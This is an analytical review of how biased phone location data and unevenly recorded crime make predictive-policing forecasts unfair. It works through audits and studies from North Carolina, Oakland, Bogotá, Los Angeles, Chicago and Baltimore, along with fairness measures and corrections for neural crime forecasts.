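| Polling places | Share by true turnout | Share by phone traffic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, whiter | 18% | 19% | +9% |
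| Older, more non-white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

The differences were calculated from unrounded shares. The 37% figure is statistically significant but uncertain, because the two shares used to calculate it each have a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Why separate tests for age and race miss part of the gap

Adding up the table's rows gives totals by age alone or by race alone. The older places have 39% of the voters and get 32% of the supplies, about 18% less than their share of voters. The more non-white places have 56% of the voters and get 46% of the supplies, also about 18% less. An auditor who made only these two comparisons would miss the 37% gap in places that are both older and more non-white.

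Older voters in North Carolina are more likely to be white, so a comparison by age alone understates the age gap in coverage. A polling place with older voters tends to have lower coverage because of their age, but it also tends to have a larger share of white voters, which is associated with higher coverage. When the researchers added the non-white share to their regression of coverage on age, the coefficient on the share over 65 went from −0.028 to −0.035, a 25% larger effect. They found no significant additional drop in coverage from the combination of age and race, so the older, more non-white places probably have the lowest coverage because both gaps apply to them.

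### What the undercount would do to a crime model

Coston and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how large the two errors could be in the earlier example of a poor district, where an undercount made the crime rate too high and the forecast too low. Their study was not about crime, and applying their figures this way assumes that the coverage gaps at polling places also exist on ordinary streets.

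Undercounting does harm mainly when it differs between places, because analysts scale phone counts up to a known total, which largely corrects an undercount that is equal everywhere. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 people present and 100 robberies a year, and the scaled phone counts have the errors found in North Carolina.

| | Older, more non-white | Younger, whiter |
|---|---|---|
| People truly present | 10,000 | 10,000 |
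| People counted | 6,300 | 13,300 |
| Actual robberies | 100 | 100 |
| Robberies per 1,000 people counted | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Robberies forecast from the count | 71 | 124 |

The true crime rate is 10 per 1,000 in both neighbourhoods. When the phone-based population count is the denominator, the 37% undercount multiplies the first neighbourhood's rate by 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The overcount makes the second neighbourhood's rate 25% too low, so the first looks more than twice as dangerous as the second.

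The last row instead uses the count as an input to the forecast. It assumes that robberies are proportional to the number of people present raised to the power of 0.75, Lafrogne-Joussier and Rollet's estimate for robbery and street theft in Chicago. The same undercount multiplies the forecast by 0.63^0.75, or about 0.71, so the first neighbourhood looks safer than it is.

The direction of the unfairness therefore depends on how the model uses the variable. Residents of the older, more non-white neighbourhood might face stops that the level of crime doesn't justify if police rank neighbourhoods by rate, or lose protection if police rank them by the forecast.

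Other inputs can change this result. Suppose crime depends only on the number of people present, A, so that ln λ = k + β ln A. Suppose also that the phone count, Â, falls short by more where the non-white share, m, is higher, so that ln Â = ln A − bm. Substituting gives

ln λ = k + β ln Â + βbm

A model that includes m, or a close proxy for it, will give that variable a positive weight of βb, even though ethnicity has no effect on crime in this example. The forecast will be accurate, but anyone who reads the coefficients could conclude that non-white neighbourhoods are inherently more dangerous. Removing m to make the model fairer would bring back the forecast error caused by the undercount.

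### How far the North Carolina result generalises

The audit compares places rather than individuals, so the lower coverage in places with older voters could be because older people use smartphones less or because they live in rural areas with poor reception. A crime forecast for these places would have the same error either way, though the remedy might differ.

The data cover one vendor and one day in one state. The researchers excluded schools, where ordinary traffic varied too much to subtract, and many other polling places they couldn't match reliably. About 21% of the state's polling places remained, although their voters closely resembled the rest in age and race. Voters are older and whiter than the general population, so Coston and colleagues think the gap among all residents could be larger. The placebo test also cannot rule out a problem that arises only on election day, such as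 some buildings closing to other visitors. Data from polling places on a Tuesday are also a poor guide to who carries a phone on a Saturday night, when many assaults happen.

*Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) examined SafeGraph data across the United States from 2018 to 2022, and its findings seem at first to contradict the audit. Most demographic biases were within about 5%, and people over 65 were not generally under-represented from 2020 on. In the median state, Black residents went from 8.8% over-represented in 2018 to 7.1% under-represented in 2022.

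But this method assumes that the devices in each neighbourhood have the same demographic make-up as its residents. If every neighbourhood had the same share of people over 65, and nobody over 65 owned a phone, the method would find no age bias. It also counts devices by where their owners live and does not test visits to other places, so it can't rule out the gaps in North Carolina.

Apart from demographic gaps, Li and colleagues also found that SafeGraph's device count fell from the equivalent of 13.4% of the US population in May 2022 to 4.9% in July, possibly because of a disruption in its data supply. Dividing crimes by raw device counts would have made the crime rate appear to rise 2.7-fold in two months, even if the number of crimes had stayed the same.

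### The bias changes with the city and the supplier

The evidence on whether phone location data under-represents poor areas is mixed. *BiasBuster* (Zeighami and Shahabi, 2024) examined the raw data behind SafeGraph, supplied by the company Veraset, in five US cities. The data captured a larger share of residents in poorer neighbourhoods, perhaps because most of it came from Android phones. Coverage was lower in neighbourhoods with more children in all five cities. In four, it was also lower in neighbourhoods with more people over 65, though this link was often very weak.

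den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, measured how much data each phone produced in the ten largest US cities. Phones from poorer areas and from areas with more Black residents generally produced less. The size of the effect varied widely. According to their models, a high share of Black residents reduced the number of data points by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose.

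These two findings are compatible because a poor neighbourhood can have many phones in a dataset even if each one reports its location less often. Its residents would then appear in a count of homes, but the data might miss their visits to a bar or a bus stop, which an ambient count has to include.

In Mexico, Veraset's data had the opposite income bias. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared Veraset and Facebook data with the census in 2,478 municipalities. Veraset's coverage was better in richer and more connected places, while Facebook's was higher overall and more even. Neighbouring municipalities tended to have similar errors, especially in the Veraset data, so averaging a place with its neighbours wouldn't remove the errors.

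High-income people can also be underrepresented in phone data. Ferres and Gauvin (2026), in *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates*, found that the top income group in Santiago, Chile, made up 31.1% of the population but only 14.4% of the users in one phone operator's call records. Across districts, however, coverage was lower where more lower-income people lived. The two results may differ because the operator classified its users by salary, while the population figures came from an index of living conditions in each area.

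### Correcting the counts

The usual correction gives each phone a weight according to where its owner lives. If a home area h has N_h residents and the dataset contains n_h of them, each observed resident stands for N_h/n_h people. The estimated number of visits to a place is then

visits = Σ (N_h / n_h) × v_h

where v_h is the number of visits there by observed residents of h, and the sum runs over all home areas.

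Zeighami and Shahabi compared weighting phones by home area with a simpler method that scales all phones by the same factor. Equal scaling gave average errors in visit counts ranging from 70% in Houston to 279% in San Francisco. Weighting by home area reduced the errors to between 41% and 63% across the five cities. Their own method, BiasBuster, then trains a neural network to estimate visits from a neighbourhood's mix of businesses, population and median income. This lowered the error by a few more percentage points in four cities and made no difference in Fargo, North Dakota. Because median income is an input, the corrected counts could bring information about poverty into a crime model meant to exclude it.

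The test conditions also favoured weighting by home area. The researchers had no true counts, so they treated the phone data as the whole population, drew a small sample from it and tried to recover the original. They sampled at random within each neighbourhood, which is what the weighting assumes.

That assumption may fail in real data. Suppose the dataset captures 40 of a neighbourhood's 800 younger residents and two of its 200 residents over 65. Each phone then gets a weight of 1,000/42, or about 24. If all 200 older residents attend a lunch at the church, the corrected count is about 48.

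Weighting by age could help, but location datasets rarely include users' ages. In *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026) inferred age and income from each user's home area. They then used a national time-use survey to add a second weight based on how people spend their day. If a daily pattern describes 30% of a demographic group in the survey but only 20% of that group's phones, phones with that pattern get 1.5 times the weight.

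In Phoenix, Boston and New York, the combined weights brought the phone data about 10% closer to the survey on a statistical measure of distance. They improved on weighting by age and income alone by just as much, which implies that the demographic weights had barely helped. The correction can still matter a lot for the places where street crime concentrates. Before the pandemic lockdowns, it raised the estimated number of times people were at the same business together by 2% in Phoenix, 4% in Boston and 24% in New York.

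A developer can't assume that another city's correction will work. Den Nijs and colleagues found that models of the bias often performed poorly in cities they had not been trained on, and they doubt that a universal correction is feasible. *Complete Trip* (2026), which describes a dataset of American journeys, points out that weighting cannot fully compensate for people who produce no location data, such as those without smartphones. If only people without phones attended the church lunch, the estimate would be zero whatever the weights.

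## Oakland and Bogotá: when crime records reflect policing and reporting

Police records miss some crimes, just as phone data miss some people. If C is the number of crimes that happen in an area, and p is the chance that somebody reports a crime or that officers find it themselves, the expected number of recorded crimes is

R = C × p

A model trained on R cannot distinguish a district with a lot of crime from one where p is high. C and p can also change independently. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates policies for Bolivia, counts victims and formal reports separately because a reform that increases trust in the police can increase reports without any change in crime.

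Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, each have 200 crimes a year, and the public reports 30% of them. Eastside has more patrols, so officers there find 40% of the crimes that nobody reports, compared with 10% in Westside. Eastside also happens to have more young residents.

| | Westside | Eastside |
|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 15 to 24 | 12% | 24% |
| True crimes | 200 | 200 |
| Reported by the public | 60 | 60 |
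| Found by patrols | 14 | 56 |
| Recorded crimes | 74 | 116 |

If age structure is the model's only predictor, the model will attribute the whole gap to age. Its coefficient will be ln(116/74)/12, or about 0.037, so each extra percentage point of young residents appears to raise crime by nearly 4%, although the true effect is zero. For a third district with Eastside's age structure and Westside's patrols, the model would forecast 116 crimes, but police would record 74. The coefficient for ambient population can be biased in the same way if police send more officers to places that attract crowds.

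More generally, suppose that true crime and the chance of recording it both vary with some variable x, so that ln C = a + βx and ln p = c + γx. Then

ln R = (a + c) + (β + γ)x

and police records reveal only the sum β + γ. Testing the model on later records won't expose the problem, because the sum keeps predicting those records well for as long as patrols and reporting habits stay the same.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

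Patrols matter most for records of offences such as drug possession, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how well police drug records in Oakland, California, match actual drug use. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics.

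Police made most of their 2010 drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other parts of the city. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police's drug records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company whose product became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks. For map cell n at time t, the expected rate of crime is

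λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ_n is the cell's usual rate and the sum runs over its past crimes, at times t_i. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and the extra risk fades at the rate ω. The formula contains no population data at all.

The researchers ran it for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. Police would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

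The estimate of drug use is the weakest part of the study. It applies national survey answers to Oakland's residents, so it could miss a neighbourhood where drug use was unusually common for local reasons. The arrests may also include dealing, which is probably more concentrated than use. But drug use would have to vary enormously between neighbourhoods to explain a 200-fold gap in arrests.

PredPol replied that its forecasts don't use drug offences or arrests. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later studied the company's real predictions, also points out that the Oakland study used no real PredPol predictions. The study shows what can happen if a police force gives such an algorithm drug records, but not that Oakland's police had done so. The city council banned predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

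### How patrols and records can reinforce each other

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes went into the next day's data. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already flagged.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this mathematically. Imagine one officer, two districts, and an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Let x be the red share of the balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The chance that the next new ball is red is then

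xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

If the two districts have equal crime, this chance is x. The urn then has no tendency towards an even split, and its long-run share is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour it started with. A district that begins with more recorded crime will therefore tend to keep receiving more of the patrols.

If λ_A is 10% and λ_B is 11%, district A has 47.6% of the crime. Starting from an even split, the chance that the next new ball is red is also 47.6%, so the red share starts to fall toward A's true share of crime. But when the red share reaches 47.6%, the chance that the next new ball is red has dropped to 45.2%, because the officer now visits A less often. The red share keeps falling, and in the long run the officer goes only to B.

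The runaway can be extremely slow, though. With these crime rates, and ignoring chance, the number of B's balls would have to grow 31-billion-fold for the urn to go from an even split to 10% red. The runaway is much faster when the difference in crime is larger or the model discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, removing 1% of the balls each day. Based on estimated drug use, the district with more recorded incidents should have got 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, its share converged on 100%.

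This result applies to crimes that officers discover on patrol. A burglary that a resident reports enters the records no matter where officers are patrolling. When the researchers gave residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries, the error was much smaller. Their formula implies that the busier Oakland district would then get about 60% of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. However, this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

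Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that discards a larger share of the crimes officers find in places they visit more. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the model should ignore 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With equal crime in both, officers might find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the model would keep nine from each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. To use the correction, a police force would need to record which crimes its officers found themselves.

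### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn of, and officers on the scene about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024). PredPol and other developers have argued that the feedback studies therefore don't apply to their products. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested whether forecasts based only on victims' reports are still biased.

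A 2014 survey covered about 10,000 people in the 19 urban districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the previous six months, and between 13% and 33% of those victims had told the police. Usaquén had 38% more victims per resident than Kennedy, but its victims were so much less likely to report the crime that police there would have received 36% fewer reports per resident.

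The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and rate of victimisation, then randomly removed crimes to match each district's reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes, both similar to PredPol's. Every day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 riskiest of the city's one-kilometre cells as hot spots. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

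The model with complete data gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model with only reported crimes gave Usaquén 20% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126%. It also required far more crime in some districts than in others before it flagged a cell.

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | True crime needed for a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|
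| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

The last column gives the average minimum, in simulated crimes per cell per day. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy. With complete data, the minimum was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar gaps, so the bias came from the records, not PredPol's particular method.

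Reporting rates in Bogotá did not follow a simple class pattern. Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, and Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, both had below-average reporting rates, with Ciudad Bolívar's at 17%. The districts with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class and working-class areas. An auditor therefore can't assume that poor areas will always get too many patrols.

Age can also affect reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite research showing that older victims are more likely to go to the police. For crimes that victims report, γ may therefore be negative for the share of young residents, in which case a model would understate how much crime young people suffer. For drug offences, γ is more likely to be positive, since young offenders are easier to catch and patrols may concentrate on them. The same age variable could therefore lead a model to underestimate one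 offence in a young district and overestimate another.

Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, which brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the correct one. But this correction multiplies every cell in a district by the same factor, so it can't identify which cells had the unreported crimes, and the model often still chose the wrong cells. The survey also recorded where people lived, not where the crime had happened. Many victims in a nightlife district are visitors, and their reporting habits would show up in the figures for their home districts.

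### Arrests in Los Angeles

The best evidence for the other side comes from a field experiment reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which studied arrests in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol. Each day, officers in a division got a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time to spare. The map came at random from either an algorithm or a police analyst, and officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report.

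Adding up the figures for the three divisions gives these totals for Black, Latino and white people:

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41% | 41% |
| Latino share | 45% | 46% |
| White share | 14% | 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 49% | 56% |
| Recorded crimes inside the boxes | 1,699 | 3,672 |
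| Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested across the divisions. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, but so did recorded crime, because the algorithm was better at choosing places where crime occurred. The higher Black share of arrests inside the boxes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40, allowing for differences between divisions). But there were so few of these arrests that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

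As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show whether arrests were biased under both maps, and it doesn't cover stops or searches that didn't lead to an arrest. It also can't rule out a feedback loop. The maps alternated at random from day to day in the same division, so any crime officers found while using one map could affect later forecasts for both.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which would work against a feedback loop. In the Los Angeles experiment, average patrol time in the algorithm's boxes was associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) also found that extra police presence in predicted boxes reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. In the formula, patrols lower C and may raise p. The rise in p probably matters more for drug possession, but the fall in C probably matters more for burglary, so a patrol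 that prevents burglaries makes an area look safer and the model may send officers elsewhere.

Defenders of these systems also argue that police record serious crimes more evenly, which is partly true. Americans reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults in 2018, compared with 38% of simple assaults. When reporting rates are high, districts can differ less. If victims in one district report 63% of robberies, no other district can have a rate more than 1.6 times as high, whereas another district's rate could be almost eight times Usaquén's 13%. Akpinar and colleagues also cite research linking neighbourhood disadvantage to the reporting of simple assault, but not of robbery or aggravated assault.

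Even serious crimes can be poorly recorded. Only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults were reported. Reporting can also change suddenly. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Allocating patrols with a model that equated fewer reports with less crime would have moved officers away from these neighbourhoods while trust was falling.

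### Accurate forecasts and unequal enforcement in Chicago

In 2022, a team at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts violent and property crime in Chicago a week ahead, in squares about 1,000 feet across. Given one square where police will record a crime and another where they won't, it gives the first a higher risk almost 90% of the time. The researchers left out drug offences because records of them may be biased.

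They then used the model to simulate a 10% rise in crime. Predicted arrests fell by about 30% on average across the city but tended to rise in wealthier neighbourhoods. They suggest that police under pressure move resources from poor areas to rich ones. Real data showed a similar pattern. Between February and the summer, crime rose by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in wealthy areas relative to the rest of the city.

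The model can predict the records well even when the police respond unequally, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether enforcement is fair. The explanation is less certain than the forecasts, because the researchers had no data on where officers were. Arrests could also fall in poor areas for other reasons, such as witnesses being less willing to help. If the explanation is right, poor neighbourhoods in Chicago get too little protection from violence and theft. This is compatible with the Oakland finding that poor neighbourhoods there get too much police attention for drugs.

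### Tests in Baltimore and with Colombian police captains

Earlier simulations seldom compared predictive policing with the simpler method it replaces, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Baltimore over 300 simulated days. Its eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reported any crimes.

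PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime on average in seven scenarios, and in six it had the smallest racial gap in police numbers relative to crime. But the researchers conclude that it amplified bias faster than the traditional method, so it might do worse over a longer period. When bias was measured by the racial gap in police numbers alone, however, it grew fastest in five scenarios under a traditional map based on the last month's crimes. In some cases, the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods.

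The simulation probably exaggerates feedback, because it gives a single officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in a neighbourhood. It also treats Baltimore's police records as the true crimes and applies the same 40% reporting rate everywhere. It therefore can't show bias that was already in the records, or the effect that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

Even if a developer corrects for unequal reporting, the police may not follow the corrected forecast. The preliminary draft *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 182 Colombian police captains judged which of two fictional neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains saw the number of reports and could look up the share of crimes that residents reported. For instance, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% imply 160 crimes, while 100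 reports at 50% imply 200.

The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when that neighbourhood had less crime. More than a third never looked up the reporting rates, although doing so was free. Advice from an algorithm that corrected for reporting did not improve their answers on average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also tended to reject the advice.

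Another new approach is to check the records before using them for a forecast. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime records and looks for those whose reporting patterns differ from the rest of their group. An auditor can use an unusual pattern to decide where to run a survey, though the pattern doesn't prove that crimes are missing. The method can't detect underreporting if victims in every comparable district are equally reluctant to call the police, because none of those districts will stand out.

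## Four US cities and Bristol: measuring unfair forecasts and trying to correct them

Developers who can't fix biased police records can still measure how a model's errors fall on each group and then adjust the model. Jiahui Wu, Vanessa Frias-Martinez and their colleagues did both for crime forecasts in Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. The fullest account is Wu's dissertation, *Fair Urban Crime Prediction with Human Mobility Big Data* (Wu, 2021). Of the related articles, *Enhancing short-term crime prediction with human mobility flows and deep learning architectures* (Wu, Abrar and colleagues, 2022) covers accuracy. *Auditing the fairness of place-based crime prediction models implemented with deep learning approaches* (Wu, Abrar and colleagues, 2023) covers the fairness audit, and *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024)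 describes the correction.

### A forecast for the next day

The model predicts whether police will record at least one crime in a census tract the next day. It makes separate predictions for property crime (burglary, larceny, vehicle theft and arson) and violent crime (aggravated assault, rape, murder and robbery). Its inputs are the day of the week, the number of crimes in the tract on each of the last 14 days, and ten daily measures of people's movements. The inputs do not include race, age or income.

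The movement data come from SafeGraph, the company whose coverage gaps the North Carolina audit examined. SafeGraph infers a phone's home from where it spends the night, and then records trips from there to shops, parks and other places. Wu scaled these trips up to the census population and calculated ten inputs for each tract:

| Input | Visitors coming in | Residents going out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips within the city | ✓ | ✓ |
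| Number of trips across the city boundary | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number of other city tracts involved | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number of counties outside the city involved | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number of states involved | ✓ | ✓ |

These inputs separate visitors from residents, unlike a single ambient count. But they are daily totals, so they don't show whether a crowd was there at lunchtime or midnight, and they don't include people's ages.

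Wu compared six methods. The most accurate was usually a neural network that uses the recent history of a tract and its eight nearest neighbours. For each month from August to December 2020, Wu trained the network on the previous seven months. Most of those training periods included the spring lockdowns, when people travelled much less than usual.

| | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
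|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property crime** | | | | |
| F1 with crime history and mobility | 0.407 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.406 |
| Relative gain from adding mobility | 5.8% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| F1 from flagging every tract | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| **Violent crime** | | | | |
| F1 with crime history and mobility | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.270 |
| Relative gain from adding mobility | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
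| F1 from flagging every tract | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The rows for flagging every tract are calculated from Wu's figures for how many tracts had a crime. If a share p of tracts has a crime on an average day, flagging every tract gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The forecasts are weak by this standard. For property crime in Minneapolis, the network barely beat flagging every tract, which requires no data. Mobility data improved the forecasts everywhere, but a 5.8% gain in Baltimore raised F1 by only about 0.02.

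The network was also slightly more accurate with mobility data alone than with crime history alone, in all four cities and for both kinds of crime. Bias in police records would still affect its forecasts if a developer left crime history out of the inputs, because the network learns from those records which tracts had a crime.

### Four measures that count residents

Wu weighted each tract by its number of residents from a given group, in order to count people instead of places. True positives (TP) are the group's residents in tracts the model correctly flagged, and false positives (FP) are those in tracts it wrongly flagged. False negatives (FN) are residents in tracts where the model missed a crime, and true negatives (TN) are those in tracts it correctly left unflagged. Each resident is counted once for every day of the test.

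A hypothetical city with four tracts shows how this works on a single day:

| Tract | Black residents | White residents | Forecast | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Flagged | Crime |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Flagged | No crime |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Not flagged | Crime |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Not flagged | No crime |

The table below gives Wu's four measures. The last column is the degree of unfairness, Wu's term for the minority group's figure divided by the white figure, minus one.

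| Measure | Formula | Black | White | Degree of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 71% | 25% | +1.86 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 67% | 20% | +2.33 |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 25% | 67% | −0.63 |
| Predicted-to-actual ratio | (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) | 1.25 | 0.67 | +0.88 |

Statistical parity compares the share of each group that lives in flagged tracts, whether or not a crime followed. The predicted-to-actual ratio, which Wu took from the Oakland drug study, compares the number of residents in flagged tracts with the number in tracts where police recorded a crime.

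The dissertation and the 2024 article both give the numerator of statistical parity as TP + FN. This must be a mistake, because TP + FN counts residents of tracts with a recorded crime, and no forecast can change that number. Wu's description in words matches TP + FP. The published parity results also change with the model's inputs, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

The sign of the false negative gap can be interpreted in two ways. Wu treats a lower rate for Black residents as unfair to them, because the model is more likely to predict crime where they live. But if patrols mainly protect people, the white residents in the example are worse off, because two thirds of those exposed to crime live in tracts where the model missed it.

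All four measures also assign people to the tract where they live. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, 2026) criticises this and proposes testing fairness across all the areas where a person regularly spends time. Under Wu's measures, someone who lives in a quiet suburb but works nights in a heavily patrolled city centre would count as unflagged, although the model's inputs include such trips.

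### Gaps between cities and groups

Most of the gaps Wu found disadvantaged minority residents, but their size varied a lot. For property crime, the false positive rate was 62% higher for Black residents than for white residents in Chicago, but only 4% higher in Minneapolis. In every city, the parity gap between Black and white residents was at least three times as large for violent crime as for property crime. The property crime gaps for Hispanic residents of Chicago were an exception, running in the opposite direction from those in the other cities.

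The gaps largely followed the police records. Tracts with more Black residents had more recorded violent crime, with rank correlations from 0.43 in Baltimore to 0.73 in Minneapolis. For white residents, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to −0.50. Wu describes this pattern as data bias, but the correlations can't show how much of it comes from differences in recording and how much from differences in crime. Even with perfect records, a useful forecast would tend to have a higher false positive rate for a group that lives in riskier tracts, as the age rule in Broward County did for the younger group.

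### What mobility data did to the gaps

Wu then compared the gaps with and without mobility data for three minority groups, on four measures, in four cities. In the table, a gap counts as wider or narrower if its size changed by more than 5%.

| Group compared with white residents | Offence | Wider | Little change | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Property | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Hispanic | Property | 11 | 2 | 3 |
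| Asian | Property | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Black | Violent | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Hispanic | Violent | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Asian | Violent | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **57** | **17** | **22** |

Mobility data made the forecasts slightly more accurate but widened 57 of the 96 gaps. The results differed sharply between cities. In Baltimore, 11 of the 12 gaps for property crime widened, while Chicago had more than half of all the gaps that narrowed.

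These counts don't show how large the gaps were. Wu reports that the parity gap for Black residents grew by 83% for property crime in Baltimore, and that the ratio of Black to white residents in flagged tracts rose by 5.8%. Since the number of residents didn't change, the parity ratio must have risen by 5.8% too. If D is the gap without mobility data, and the gap kept the same direction, then

1 + 1.83D = 1.058 × (1 + D)

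which gives a D of about 0.075. Black residents therefore went from being about 7.5% more likely than white residents to live in a flagged tract to about 14% more likely. The same calculation for violent crime in Chicago, where the gap shrank by 22%, implies a change from about 3 times as likely to about 2.6 times. Mobility data made Baltimore less fair and Chicago fairer by this measure, but the remaining gap in Chicago was far larger.

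Percentage changes in a gap can also be huge when the original gap is tiny. The largest change in Wu's tables is a 466-fold increase in the gap measured by the predicted-to-actual ratio for Black residents and violent crime. It apparently comes from Minneapolis, where the gap would have grown from about 0.01% to 5%.

Wu examined two possible causes of the gaps. The first was that the mobility data acted as a proxy for race. The ten inputs explained 82% of the variation in the number of Black residents between Baltimore's tracts, and 80% for white residents in Austin. These figures probably exaggerate the proxy effect, because a larger tract has more residents of every group and more trips. Predicting each group's share of residents would be a better test. The gaps didn't consistently widen most where the inputs best predicted a group's numbers, and Wu concluded that this kind of bias had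 little effect.

The other suspected cause was the algorithm itself, because the network with mobility data often flagged tracts with relatively more minority residents. But that pattern is almost the same as a change in statistical parity, so it describes the wider gaps without explaining them. Uneven SafeGraph coverage could also have caused them.

Wu also proposed that a city adopt mobility data if they improve accuracy and at least one of the four measures gets no worse for any minority group. Chicago's property crime forecast passes this test, and Baltimore's fails. The rule is lenient because a city can rely on whichever measure looks best, and because it is based only on changes in the measures. Chicago's forecast passes even though its false positive rate is still 62% higher for Black residents.

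### Estimating what people don't report

For cities that fail, Wu and Frias-Martinez designed a correction for unreported crime. It gives the neural network two branches and multiplies their outputs:

recorded crimes = estimated true crimes × estimated reporting rate

One branch estimates the true number of crimes from crime history and mobility data. The other estimates a reporting rate between 0 and 1 from census data on the tract and its neighbours. For property crime, the census variables are the poverty and unemployment rates. For violent crime, they are the poverty rate, the ratio of men to women, the share of female householders with children, and the shares of people who are adults, have never married, were born abroad or can't speak English. The researchers train both branches together to match police records. They forecast using only the estimate of true crimes, and flag tracts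 where that estimate is above the city's average for the day.

The adult share is the model's only measure of age structure, and the model uses it only to estimate how much violent crime people report. Suppose victims report violence at the same rate everywhere, but tracts with fewer adults have more of it because more teenagers live there. The network could match the records by assigning those tracts a higher reporting rate. When the researchers then set the reporting rate aside, the forecast would miss some of the real violence in those tracts.

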